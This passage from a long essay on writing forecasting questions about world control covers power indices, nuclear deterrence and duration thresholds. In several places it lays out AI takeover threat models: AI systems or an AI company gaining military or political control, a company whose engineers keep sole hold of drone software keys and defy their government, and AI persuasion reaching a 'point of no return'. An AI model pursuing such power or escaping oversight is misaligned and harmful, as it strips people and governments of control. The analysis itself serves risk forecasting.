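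The table shows this calculation for the United States and China. The spending shares are SIPRI's figures for 2025. The other shares are rounded approximations for recent years, so the results are not official scores.

| Share of world total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 4% | 17% |
| Urban population | 6% | 20% |
| Iron and steel production | 4% | 53% |
| Primary energy consumption | 16% | 27% |
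| Military spending | 33% | 12% |
| Military personnel | 6% | 10% |
| Average | 12% | 23% |

China comes first because four of the six components measure the size of a country's population and heavy industry. Steel accounts for a large part of its lead over the United States, but without steel China would still lead by 17% to 13%. With only the two military components, the United States would lead by about 20% to 11%. China was already ahead in the official scores for 2007, by 19.9% to 14.2%. Bangladesh ranked above Australia that year, and Israel came 46th, although it is widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

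A question that used the index with the draft question's threshold of one half could resolve No even if one country had the only army on Earth. Suppose that every other country disbanded its armed forces, leaving the United States with all of the world's military spending and personnel. The United States would score only 38%, because it would still have small shares of the world's people and steel. China would score 53% in the same position.

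Data errors can also distort scores. In an earlier version of the index, a typo in Russia's troop numbers for 2000 raised the country's score from 5% to 11%.

Kitchen makes a more basic objection, calling it a "category mistake" to read the index as a measure of a state's overall ability to impose its will. Researchers designed it to explain broad patterns in how great powers have behaved. He thinks a single total makes little sense because power depends on the opponent.

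### Beckley's measure

The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks a single measure can work if it subtracts what a country needs to feed, police and protect its own people. In a 2018 article, *The Power of Nations*, he argued that indicators such as GDP and the Composite Index count everything a country has without making this deduction. A poor country with a billion inhabitants may produce a great deal and have little left over to use abroad. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his later book, describes his approach as a balance sheet for each country, with liabilities subtracted from assets.

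Few countries have records good enough for a full balance sheet over two centuries, so Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person as a shortcut. GDP stands for size and GDP per person for efficiency.

SIPRI's figures imply that GDP in 2025 was about $30.8 trillion in the United States and $19.8 trillion in China. With populations of 340 million and 1.4 billion, GDP per person was about $91,000 and $14,000. The American score is therefore about ten times the Chinese one. At purchasing-power parity, where China's economy is roughly a third larger than America's, the ratio drops to a little over two.

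Beckley tested the measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years, and it predicted the outcomes more accurately than the gross indicators did. One of his cases is nineteenth-century China, which had a larger economy than Britain but lost the Opium Wars. He also replaced the indicators used in recent statistical studies from leading journals with his measure, which improved the fit in most of them.

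This is good evidence that gross totals overrate poor, populous countries, but weaker evidence about a future conflict between nuclear powers, since much of the record comes from before 1945. People also draw different, though compatible, conclusions from the same measure. Beckley infers that America's lead is much larger than most people assume. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* applies his measure and finds that China is a stronger rival than any the United States faced in the twentieth century.

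Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of measure. The Composite Index has ranked China ahead of the United States for decades. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) uses another measure and finds 26 scenarios in which China overtakes the United States before 2060, most often in the early 2040s. On Beckley's measure, at market exchange rates, the United States scores ten times as high as China.

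GDP also counts twice in Beckley's formula, which magnifies errors. Kitchen mentions that Nigeria's reported GDP rose by 89% overnight in 2014 when its statisticians updated their methods. That change would have raised Nigeria's score 3.6-fold.

A worse problem with the formula for the draft question is that conquering poor countries lowers the conqueror's GDP per person, which can outweigh the gain in total GDP. An actor that ruled the whole planet would have a GDP of about $130 trillion and 8.3 billion subjects, so its score would be about two-thirds of what the United States alone has now. The measure therefore can't be used to check whether an actor controls the world, though it may help predict who would win a war.

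### Nuclear weapons

All of these measures treat military power as additive, so an actor with 95% of it should be able to defeat whoever has the other 5%. Nuclear weapons break this assumption. France accounts for 2.4% of world military spending, but a single French missile submarine carries 16 nuclear missiles. An actor with nearly all of the world's other forces could not occupy Paris without risking its own largest cities.

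An attacker can remove this risk only by destroying almost all of a country's nuclear weapons at once. Suppose the country has 50 weapons and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one before launch. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only an 8% chance of destroying all 50 (0.95^50), and on average two or three survive. If the chance for each weapon is 99%, the chance of destroying them all is 61% for 50 weapons and 5% for 300.

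In practice, the chances aren't independent. Whether all the missiles on a submarine survive or are all lost depends on whether the attacker can find the submarine. Buying twice as many bombers wouldn't help an attacker who didn't know where it was.

A small nuclear arsenal lets its owner keep others from taking control, but it doesn't give the owner control over them. North Korea, for example, can deter an invasion but can't set South Korea's taxes. Nuclear threats are also less believable in smaller disputes. An actor with 95% of the world's conventional forces could probably dictate trade rules to a nuclear state, which would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over tariffs.

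Hendrycks and colleagues name two levels of power. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue adversaries widely while nuclear deterrence still holds. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can defeat deterrence too, and its rivals' fate depends on what it chooses to do. A forecaster who takes "control" to mean subnuclear dominance should give a higher probability than one who takes it to mean a strategic monopoly.

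### Testing capability instead of size

A question writer can ask whether an actor could disarm every rival without unacceptable losses, instead of asking about its share of military capacity. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough for world domination, requires this ability. This test accounts properly for nuclear weapons, since one surviving nuclear-armed submarine would be enough for a No. The writer still has to define unacceptable losses, because a dictator who would accept ten million deaths needs a much smaller lead than a government that would accept none.

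Hendrycks and colleagues mention several ways AI could make such an advantage possible: sensors that reveal submarines, systems that locate mobile missile launchers, deceptions that leave an enemy unsure what is happening, and missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a hypothetical example. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. The United States allocated $9.9 billion to these submarines in 2025. Measuring military capacity by share of spending would still count such sums in full even if the submarines became easy to find.

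Outsiders could rarely tell before a war that an actor had this capability. A navy that learned to track its rivals' submarines would keep quiet about it, because rivals who found out would change their patrols or build something else. A weaker state might pretend to have the same ability. Tests wouldn't settle the matter, since nobody can rehearse a simultaneous attack on every real launcher in another country. Even the attackers might not know whether they had the capability, because a plan that worked in every simulation could fail in a real attack if one problem affected all the weapons at once.

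Even counting weapons can be hard. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the Soviets had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. A resolver would have much less evidence for judging whether one country could destroy all of another's missiles.

A resolver can observe how rivals behave. If nuclear states dismantled their weapons after an ultimatum or handed over the launch codes, the capability was probably real, or at least they believed it was. But relying on this evidence changes the question to one about an advantage that somebody has used.

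### Forces without soldiers

AI could make the existing statistics less accurate as measures of military capacity. Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026) reproduces the Composite Index's rules for counting troops, which include only people under a national government's command who are ready for combat on January 1. If a country replaced a million soldiers with a million armed robots, its share of military personnel would fall.

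Spending figures would include the robots, but their price might not reflect their military value. SIPRI reports that Russia has turned to large numbers of cheap weapons, including drones that partly make up for its losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles. If a $1,000 drone can replace a $100,000 missile, an army that switches to drones can keep its strength while its share of world spending shrinks. A software update could also make an entire fleet far more effective overnight without changing the number of drones or their cost.

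Cyber capability is even harder to count. A way into an enemy's power grid is valuable only until the enemy fixes the flaw. States keep such methods secret, and finding them may cost very little. One of the main uncertainties Pruet and colleagues list is how far AI will lower the resources needed for cyberattacks. If the cost fell a hundredfold, an actor could have the means to shut down a country and barely appear in the spending data.

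A country may also have the technology but be unable to use it well. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. Two countries with identical models and drones could therefore perform very differently in a war.

The statistics also rest on the assumption that military power belongs to states. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) considers the possibility that AGI will shift power to individuals or to AI systems themselves. The SIPRI and Correlates of War data have no column that would show such a shift. The Composite Index has a similar gap for the past, because it usually leaves out colonial forces with their own administration. It would therefore omit one of the largest armies of the early nineteenth century, the East India Company's, which had roughly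 200,000 soldiers, more than the British government's own peacetime army.

### When an AI company is a military power

The Metaculus question on whether an AI company will be a military power five years after AGI, which stood at 6% in November 2025, needs criteria that don't depend on having an army. A company could count if it met all three of these conditions:

1. It operates weapons or cyber tools that have destroyed or disabled targets in a war, or in a test that a government has confirmed.
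2. Running these forces costs at least as much as the world's twentieth-largest military budget. In 2025 that was Algeria's, at $25.4 billion.
3. It has used the forces, or refused to use them, against its home government's orders, and the government has failed to take control of them within 30 days.

SpaceX, which now also develops AI, is a real case for testing these criteria. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to provide Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. The decision mattered in a war between two states, but SpaceX would not qualify, because Starlink provided communications and wasn't a weapon, and the request came from Ukraine, not from the company's home government. This is consistent with the actor clause, under which the power to forbid particular uses is not control. Someone who considers a private veto over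 a naval attack to be military power would want looser criteria.

The other case adds detail to the drone contractor imagined earlier. Suppose a company flies 40,000 armed drones for its government at a cost of $30 billion a year. The drones have fought in a war, and only the company's engineers hold the software keys. The company meets the first two conditions. It would also meet the third if it refused a government order to attack and officials still couldn't fly the drones a month later.

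Before such a dispute, the answer would be No, even though the company could already defy the government. A forecaster would have to estimate both the chance of an open conflict and the chance that the company could win it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that some company will have such a fleet and a 20% chance that it will then successfully defy its government, she should answer 2%. Replacing the third condition with a rule about who holds the keys would bring her answer closer to 10%, but the resolver would then need access to secret contracts.

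### The military clause

For the draft question, a share of military spending is too easy to reach, and a capability test is too hard to check. Requiring an actor to have half of world military spending and no nuclear-armed rivals is harder to meet than a spending share alone and easier to check than a capability test. The United States currently meets neither condition, because it accounts for a third of world military spending and eight other states have nuclear weapons.

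The combination can still go wrong. It would miss a secret or unused strategic monopoly, and it would miss an actor that left its rivals' missiles in place because it could shoot them all down. It could produce a misleading Yes if all the nuclear states but one disarmed by treaty and that one then doubled its budget. It also ignores other deterrents, such as an engineered virus, because there are no reliable public estimates of who has them. The added text reads:

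An actor controls half of the world in military terms if it controls forces that account for at least half of world military spending in any calendar year through 2049, and no other actor has nuclear weapons on December 31 of that year. Military spending means spending by any actor, including companies and AI systems, on armed forces, weapons and the means of cyberattack, converted at market exchange rates. Weapons that an actor makes for its own use count at the price of similar weapons. Spending on a force counts toward the actor that controls the force, even if another actor pays. An actor has nuclear weapons if it can decide to launch them without another actor's consent. An unused military advantage does not count by itself.

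## Setting the threshold and the duration

The draft question counts an actor as controlling the world if it exceeds the threshold for one year. It would treat an actor that produced half of world output in 2041 and a tenth in 2042 the same as one that ruled for a thousand years. The question therefore has to specify how long control must last as well as how large a share it requires.

### Peak, lasting and snapshot questions

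A question about peak control resolves yes if an actor's share reaches the threshold at any time before the deadline. A question about lasting control resolves yes if the share stays above the threshold for a stated period. A snapshot question concerns the share on one date, such as five years after AGI.

At the same threshold and deadline, lasting control can never be more probable than peak control, because an actor that stays above half for ten years must first reach half. The gap between them can be large. Suppose a forecaster has these beliefs about what will begin before 2050:

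- 85%: no actor reaches half.
- 8%: an actor reaches half and loses it within a year.
- 4%: an actor holds half for ten to fifty years.
- 3%: an actor holds half indefinitely.

If the resolver can wait long enough to see how each case turns out, the forecaster should give 15% for peak control, 7% for control lasting ten years and 3% for permanent control. Quoting the 15% as the chance of a permanent takeover would overstate that chance fivefold. Even if the ten-year question resolved Yes, she should be only 43% confident (3 out of 7) that the control was permanent.

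Her answer to a snapshot question depends on when control begins. Suppose it is equally likely to begin at any time from 2027 through 2049, and durations in the long cases are spread evenly from ten to fifty years. The chance that some actor is above half on January 1, 2050 is then just under 7%. The snapshot includes nearly all of the long cases but only about one in fifty of the short ones. It would also include an actor that had passed half only the day before.

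Forecasts of economic growth may show the same effect. In the Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, Barnett asked about growth of at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. The combined forecast was 57% in October 2024. Another Metaculus question asks about growth five years after AGI. In July 2026, its median forecast was 7.41%, and its combined forecast gave about a 25% chance of more than 11.6%. Both forecasts could be reasonable, since the first question gives growth 15 chances to reach the threshold. But they were made almost two years apart and may have come from different people. The second question also may not be about a single year, since "average annual" growth in its title could mean growth in the fifth year or the average over all five.

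A small change of tense can turn a snapshot question, about a single moment, into a peak question, about any time in a period. The Metaculus series on the world after AGI asks whether there "will have been" a third world war, which covers all five years after AGI. But will_aldred's question asks whether an AI company will "be" a military power at the end of those five years, so a company that built an army two years after AGI and lost it to its government a year later would not count.

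### What a deadline cuts off

A deadline excludes lasting control that begins late. If the forecaster's ten years must be complete before 2050, control has to begin before 2040. That leaves 13 of the 23 possible starting years, so her answer drops from 7% to about 4%. If she thought three quarters of the cases would begin in the 2040s, her answer would drop to less than 2%. Someone who expects AI to transform the world in the 2040s could therefore be very worried and still give a very low number.

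Metaculus plans to resolve its singleton question in 2050. If a singleton formed in 2048, the resolver would have two years of evidence on whether it was going to last.

The solution is to set one deadline for the start of control and a later one for the end of the observation period. Forecasters could then watch until the end of the 2050s to see whether control that began by the end of 2049 lasts. But they would have to wait longer for a score. With a thirty-year requirement, some would wait until the late 2070s, and many would not live to see the result.

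The title also has to change. Metaculus tells question writers that a title should not mislead readers about when a question might resolve. "Before 2050" would mislead them if the answer might not be known until 2059.

### A bet on peak growth

A bet agreed in August 2026 shows how precise peak wording can be. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on explosive economic growth in the United States, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against it. The odds break even at a probability of 20%, so presumably MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower.

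According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, meaning the highest figure for any quarter up to a year earlier. Using the peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 88 and recovered to 102 a year later, it would have grown by 16% in that year but be only 2% above its peak. Metaculus has a question with similar protection, about when world GDP will first be 25% higher than in every previous year.

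The other terms deal with less obvious problems:

- The bet names one official data series, down to its code.
- Only human beings count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.
- The bet settles as soon as a data release shows a qualifying quarter.
- If the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the third official estimate for that quarter.
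- Revisions after settlement don't reopen the bet.
- A neutral arbiter decides disputes, for example if the government abandons the series. The parties have still to choose one.

The rule for close calls matters because peak wording magnifies the effect of measurement errors. Suppose an actor's true share of world output is 47% every year, and the published estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The estimate for any one year has about a 7% chance of exceeding 50%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one estimate exceeds 50% over 23 years is about 80%.

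A peak can be brief even if it is measured perfectly. If American output per person jumped by 15% and collapsed the next quarter, MacAskill's side would still win the bet. That is fine for a bet on whether explosive growth will happen at all, but a question about control also needs a minimum duration.

### The United States after 1945

A question writer can test a threshold by applying it to past cases, such as the United States after the Second World War. *US Militarization and GDP* (2013), a sociologist's blog post, quotes a book by McNally that puts American manufacturing at half of world output by the end of the war. In 1948, the State Department's *Report by the Policy Planning Staff*, written by the diplomat George Kennan, estimated that the country had about 50% of the world's wealth and 6.3% of its population.

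Both figures are rough, but a draft question asking whether one country had half the world's wealth would probably have resolved Yes. Yet Kennan did not think the United States controlled the world. He wrote that it was "greatly over-extended" in its thinking about the Far East, where its controls could not last long. He also worried that Congress would approve aid to Europe too late. The actor clause would avoid this false Yes, because the US government did not decide what most American companies and households did with their property.

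Some of the lead existed only because other countries were in ruins. A country with a third of world output will reach half without growing if everyone else's output falls by half. Such a lead shrinks as the others recover. The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018) puts the American share of world GDP at 40% in 1960, 39% in 1970 and 26% in 1980, and attributes much of the fall to growth in western Europe and Japan. The United States had paid for part of Europe's recovery through the Marshall Plan.

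The United States also had a nuclear monopoly, which Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates from the first American test on July 16, 1945 to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. The United States probably accounted for more than half of world military spending in 1945, and no other country had nuclear weapons that December. The military clause drafted earlier would therefore have resolved Yes for 1945, even though the United States could not get Soviet troops out of eastern Europe.

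The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that the United States had fewer than a dozen bomb cores in 1946, when planners estimated they needed about four hundred bombs. President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile only in 1947. Published counts still differ. For 1948, Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 110 weapons, while The Past's *The ultimate arms race* gives 50 at the end of the year.

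Requiring control to last would fix the military clause if the required period were long enough. The US nuclear monopoly lasted four years if the first Soviet test ended it. Gordin points out that people who predicted when the Soviet Union would "have a bomb" could have meant a working reactor, a first test, a sizable stockpile or a force able to reach American cities. The military clause requires weapons that an actor can launch, so under its wording the monopoly might have lasted five or six years. A five-year requirement would be uncomfortably close to that, and ten years would be safer.

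Forecasters at the time also had trouble predicting how long the monopoly would last, and their estimates ranged from two years to forever. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, gave several estimates in late 1945, the last of which was 15 to 20 years. He knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. According to Gordin, he failed to account for how ruthlessly Stalin would force the Soviet economy to serve the effort to build a Soviet bomb. Whether control lasts depends partly on how hard the losers try to catch up, and a forecaster who knows the leader's advantages in detail may be too confident that it will last.

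### The British Empire around 1920

The British Empire covered 35.5 million square kilometres in 1920, about 24% of the world's land. In 1913 it had about 412 million people, or 23% of the world's population. With a threshold of one fifth, Britain would have counted as controlling the world by either measure. Yet it agreed to independence for most of Ireland in 1921, and it could not give orders to the United States or France.

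More than half of the empire's land belonged to Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, which mostly governed themselves. Without them, Britain's share of land falls to about 11%. Its share of population falls by only about a percentage point, because most of the empire's people lived in India. Parliament in London still had the legal power to legislate for all four countries, so a resolver who went by legal authority would report a much larger share of land than one who went by who governed in practice.

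| Draft test | United States, 1945–1949 | British Empire, about 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of world wealth, including all private property | Yes | No |
| Half of world manufacturing | Yes | No |
| A fifth of the world's land | No | Yes |
| A fifth of the world's population | No | Yes |
| The military clause, in any one year | Probably yes | No |
| The military clause, for ten years | No | No |

Requiring control of more than half the world also ensures that only one actor can qualify at a time, whereas two actors could each control a third. Raising the threshold further, to 80% for instance, would exclude more false alarms but also a ruler who controls 70%.

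These cases may understate the danger of one actor holding half. The United States sent most of its soldiers home soon after 1945, partly because they and their families demanded it. An actor with an army of AI systems would not face that demand, so it might do much more with the same share.

### Rulers with a modest share

The actors with large shares of world output have often not been the ones that ruled large parts of the world. China and India together produced about half of the world's output until the early nineteenth century, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE*. Yet Kokotajlo points out in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that by 1700 European powers already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. No single European state controlled the world, but their combined reach was far greater than their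 share of output. A resolver who looked only at output in 1700 would have focused on Asia and missed that reach.

A single ruler could be in a similar position in the future. The ruler of a state with 15% of world output and 20% of the AI chips could dictate other states' laws if those states had disarmed under threat. Questions that require half of world output or half of computing power would then resolve No. The ruler would meet the military clause, since the other states would have hardly any forces and no nuclear weapons.

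Another option is to compare the leader with its nearest rival. A state with 30% of world output would produce more than forty times as much as its nearest rival if a hundred other states split the rest evenly. But a ratio alone gives false alarms too. The United States already spends almost three times as much on its military as China does, so a question with a threshold of twice the nearest rival's military spending would resolve Yes today.

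None of these measures would detect a scenario that Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue and voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. The oligarchs might have no weapons, and their fortunes might be small by the standards of their time.

### When control counts as irreversible

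A question could also require that control be irreversible, as Stead and Hobbs do in their definition of extreme power concentration. But this is a claim about what would happen if somebody challenged the ruler, and it can't be confirmed by any set date. If the ruler fell after three years, the claim would be false, but fifty years in power wouldn't prove it true, because a regime can fall even later than that, as the Soviet Union did after 69 years.

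According to Stead and Hobbs, rulers have usually lost power because they died, their own generals and officials turned on them, or a rival country or company overtook them. Each of these causes suggests an event a resolver could look for.

| Observable substitute | Could give a false Yes | Could give a false No |
|---|---|---|
| The actor stays above half for ten years | Rivals are steadily catching up | Control begins too late to observe |
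| Control survives a change of leader | An elected government hands over to the next | The ruler is an AI system and never needs a successor |
| The actor defeats a challenge | The challenge was weak or staged | Nobody dares to try |
| The actor's share keeps rising | A temporary boom | The actor already has nearly everything |

A failed challenge is probably the best single piece of evidence because it tests the claim directly, but it is a poor requirement. The most secure ruler might never face a challenge, and the question would then resolve No. Requiring a change of leader has a similar problem, since Stead and Hobbs warn that values built into AI systems could persist without the deaths and gradual changes of mind that have ended past regimes.

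Duration is weaker evidence but applies to every kind of actor. Question writers can use it as the requirement and ask about the other events separately. For example, they could ask whether an actor that has held control for ten years will remain in power through its next change of leader.

### The point of no return

So far, control has meant something people can see. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is an earlier "point of no return", the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. AI systems might not gain political control until years later.

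He gives three examples. In the first, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to make safe, and other developers are about to build their own and can't be persuaded to wait. In the second, weaker AI is spreading through the economy so profitably that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI-driven persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that governments no longer take warnings seriously. An observer checking for robot armies or a change of government would find nothing unusual in any of these cases.

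His argument about GDP adds a reason why statistics could lag behind. Advances in AI would lead to both faster growth and a point of no return, but after different delays. Speeding up the whole economy requires designing products, building factories and making AI cheaper than human workers. An AI system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but it might be worth the price as the secret adviser to a political faction. Wars can also be faster than investment, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

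Kokotajlo says these arguments are not conclusive and that the point of no return could also come after growth speeds up, but in a later review of the post he wrote that it will probably come before. His historical evidence is suggestive at best. He says European powers had conquered much of the world by 1700, about 150 years before world growth really accelerated, but he warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

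The point of no return also depends on who is trying to prevent the takeover. A few researchers who can only publish warnings may run out of options years before a government that can cut the power to data centres. Kokotajlo defines it from the standpoint of people working to reduce AI risk, and adds that their influence may fade gradually and perhaps began to do so years ago. It is a poor event to write into resolution criteria because a resolver would have to agree with the forecasters about which people and measures count, then judge what those people could have achieved.

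It still affects how people read a deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives a 12% chance that humanity will pass a point of no return before 2050, with each year from 2027 equally likely. She expects the actor responsible to gain control of half the world five years later and keep it.

- If the question asks whether an actor will reach half before 2050, the point of no return has to come before 2045, and she should answer about 9%.
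- If the question also requires ten complete years before 2050, it has to come before 2035, and she should answer about 4%.

A reader who took the 4% as her estimate of the danger before 2050 would understate it by a factor of three. Extending the observation period to the late 2050s, to see whether control lasts, brings her answer back to 9%, but no extension would count the cases in which the actor reaches half after 2049. Anyone using a forecast to decide how much time is left for prevention should also subtract the expected delay. If visible control is most likely around 2045, a safety measure that will be ready in 2043 could be three years late.

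A peak question could also resolve Yes before any point of no return, or without one ever occurring. An actor might reach half of world output while its rivals could still cut its lead, as western Europe and Japan did with the United States.

### The threshold and duration clause

The draft question now has three tests, for output, computing power and military forces, but doesn't specify how many an actor must pass. Controlling half of the chips seems too little on its own, since other actors could still bomb the data centres or own most of everything else. The military test is the only one that involves rivals, so passing it can be enough. An actor that fails it should have to pass both other tests.

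Ten years is a reasonable period. It is more than twice as long as the American nuclear monopoly, and longer than two presidential terms, so control that depended on one American president would normally have to survive a succession. But a strict rule of ten years in a row would be fragile. With the same measurement errors as before, an actor with a true share of 53% would have only about a 50% chance of showing more than half in all ten years. If one bad year is allowed after the first, the chance rises to about 82%. The opening of the draft changes, and a paragraph follows the three tests:

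> Will a single actor gain control of at least half of the world before 2050 and keep it for ten years? The answer is Yes if the same actor passes the military test, or both the economic test and the computing power test, in at least nine of ten consecutive calendar years, including the first, which can be no later than 2049. The tests stay the same after 2049. The count continues if control passes to a successor whom the actor chose or who took over under the actor's own rules. If anyone else takes over, the count starts again. A Yes requires neither a challenge to the actor's control nor proof that the control is irreversible.

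## Choosing who or what resolves the question

Someone has to apply the draft question's tests every year, possibly through 2058. Part of the job is looking up figures such as world output and military spending. The rest takes judgement, especially the actor clause, which depends on who could overrule whom.

### Published data

A data series is usually the cheapest way to resolve a question, because its publisher has already paid for the work. It also lets anyone check the ruling. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index to resolve its question about how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian. In Wave 9 of its expert panel (May to June 2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of four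 or more by 2040, and a 5% chance of five or more.

Using the index leaves the definition of authoritarianism to the Economist Intelligence Unit's analysts instead of the resolver. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a count of four as two of today's eight largest democracies backsliding. But if the question covers whichever ten economies are largest in 2040, the count could also rise without any country becoming less free, for example if an authoritarian country's economy outgrew Canada's.

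An employee of the publisher can also tamper with the data. Polymarket, a site where people bet cryptocurrency on news events, has settled bets on the war in Ukraine with a map by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. One market asked whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by November 15, 2025. Under the rules reproduced by the data site Struct, the answer was Yes if the map showed any part of one road intersection in red by the deadline, even if Russia lost the intersection the next day.

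Just before the market resolved, someone edited the Institute for the Study of War's map to show a Russian advance to the intersection. Polymarket paid out on Yes, and the advance was gone from the map by the next morning. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that some bettors stood to gain as much as 33,000%, or $1 for a share bought at about 0.3 cents. The institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) calls the edit unauthorized and dates it to the night of November 15–16, US Eastern time. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the false advance almost a day earlier, before 10:48 UTC on November 15. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired a staff member.

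Traders had bet $289,000 on the November 15 deadline. Responsible Statecraft reports a total of $1.3 million for the Myrnohrad market, which presumably includes other deadlines. The rules said that temporary errors in the map would not count, but Polymarket paid before anyone had confirmed the error. A waiting period would probably have prevented this. The Institute for the Study of War now posts a note on the map while its team is editing and another when the day's changes are final. It also objects to anyone using its maps to settle bets, so question writers can't assume that a publisher will help them.

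The choice of proxy made the fraud easier. Another Polymarket contract, also listed by Struct, required the map to show the whole of Myrnohrad in red by December 31, and a false edit that large would have been much easier to notice. But rules like the one for the intersection seem to be common. In a market that included Pokrovsk's train station, Polymarket counted the station as captured if any part of its icon was red.

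A market on another city, Kupiansk, resolved Yes on October 29, 2025, after $1.6 million of trading, according to Polyguana's *Will Russia capture Kupiansk by December 31?*. Responsible Statecraft reports that the think tank's map showed Russia holding a railway in the city that day, while two competing maps did not. The mapmakers may have disagreed in good faith, since front lines are hard to locate during a battle, but the choice of map in effect determined how the market resolved.

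### The author or the platform's staff

A question's author can resolve it, as in Carlini's question ("I'll decide"). The author knows what the question was supposed to mean, can deal with events that nobody foresaw, and usually works without pay. But authors may have a stake in the answer, change their minds or lose interest, and a 40-year-old who wrote the draft question today would be 73 when it closed.

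Organisations last longer than individuals and can specialise in writing rules. The Forecasting Research Institute had to interpret its own rules for the Wave 9 question about a major government restricting the initial release of an AI system. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected it early pointed to new EU powers due to take effect in August 2026, and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to warrant restrictions. Those who expected it late argued that companies' own restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its release.

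The US directive of June 12 on Anthropic's models did not count because it came after their release. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch the news about another model, GPT-5.6, for government actions that might count. The rules could be hard to apply if a company delayed a release at officials' request, since people would disagree about whether that was a restriction or a favour.

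The largest dispute about the word "control" was over Polymarket's market on a US invasion of Venezuela. Its rules, as copied in Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*, required "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". On January 3, 2026, American special forces seized the country's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Quartz reports that the raid killed 75 people and that President Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela.

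Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion. The company said in a note, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *What's an invasion?*, that Trump's statement alone did not turn a "snatch-and-extract mission" into an invasion. It added that he had also mentioned talks with the Venezuelan government. The price of Yes fell below 5%. One trader complained that Polymarket was redefining words at will.

Quartz reported that more than $10.5 million had been bet on the 2026 deadlines at the time. Accrue later reported $11.4 million for those deadlines, or $14.2 million including the deadline at the end of 2025. The markets for all three deadlines that had passed closed at 0%.

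Polymarket's reading was reasonable, but so was the traders'. The soldiers controlled Maduro's compound while they were inside it, and the compound is a portion of Venezuela. The rule also depended on what the US government intended, which outsiders could only infer from conflicting statements. Under the draft question's actor clause, the resolver would ask whether the US government could now decide what happened in Venezuela without the Venezuelan government being able to overrule it. That would be easier to observe, but it could take months.

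Kalshi, a rival exchange, also has its staff decide. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Kalshi market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The rules required the figure to come from a major news source. The New York Times published one within minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi stuck with the first although the second was correct. The draft question could have the same problem, because agencies revise estimates of world output for years.

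### A vote of token holders

Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA make the final decision on disputed Polymarket answers. The Defiant (2026) explains that traders can challenge a proposed answer twice before it goes to a vote. According to *Mantic Monday*, voters on the losing side lose tokens to the winners. Each voter therefore tries to vote the way the others will, and the true answer is the most obvious one to expect others to choose. Token holders also have a reason to vote honestly, because their tokens would lose value if people stopped trusting the votes.

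These incentives can fail when a voter has more money in the bet than in the tokens. A trader with $100,000 of tokens and a bet that pays $1 million would profit from a false ruling even if all the tokens became worthless. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. The Defiant adds that in most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

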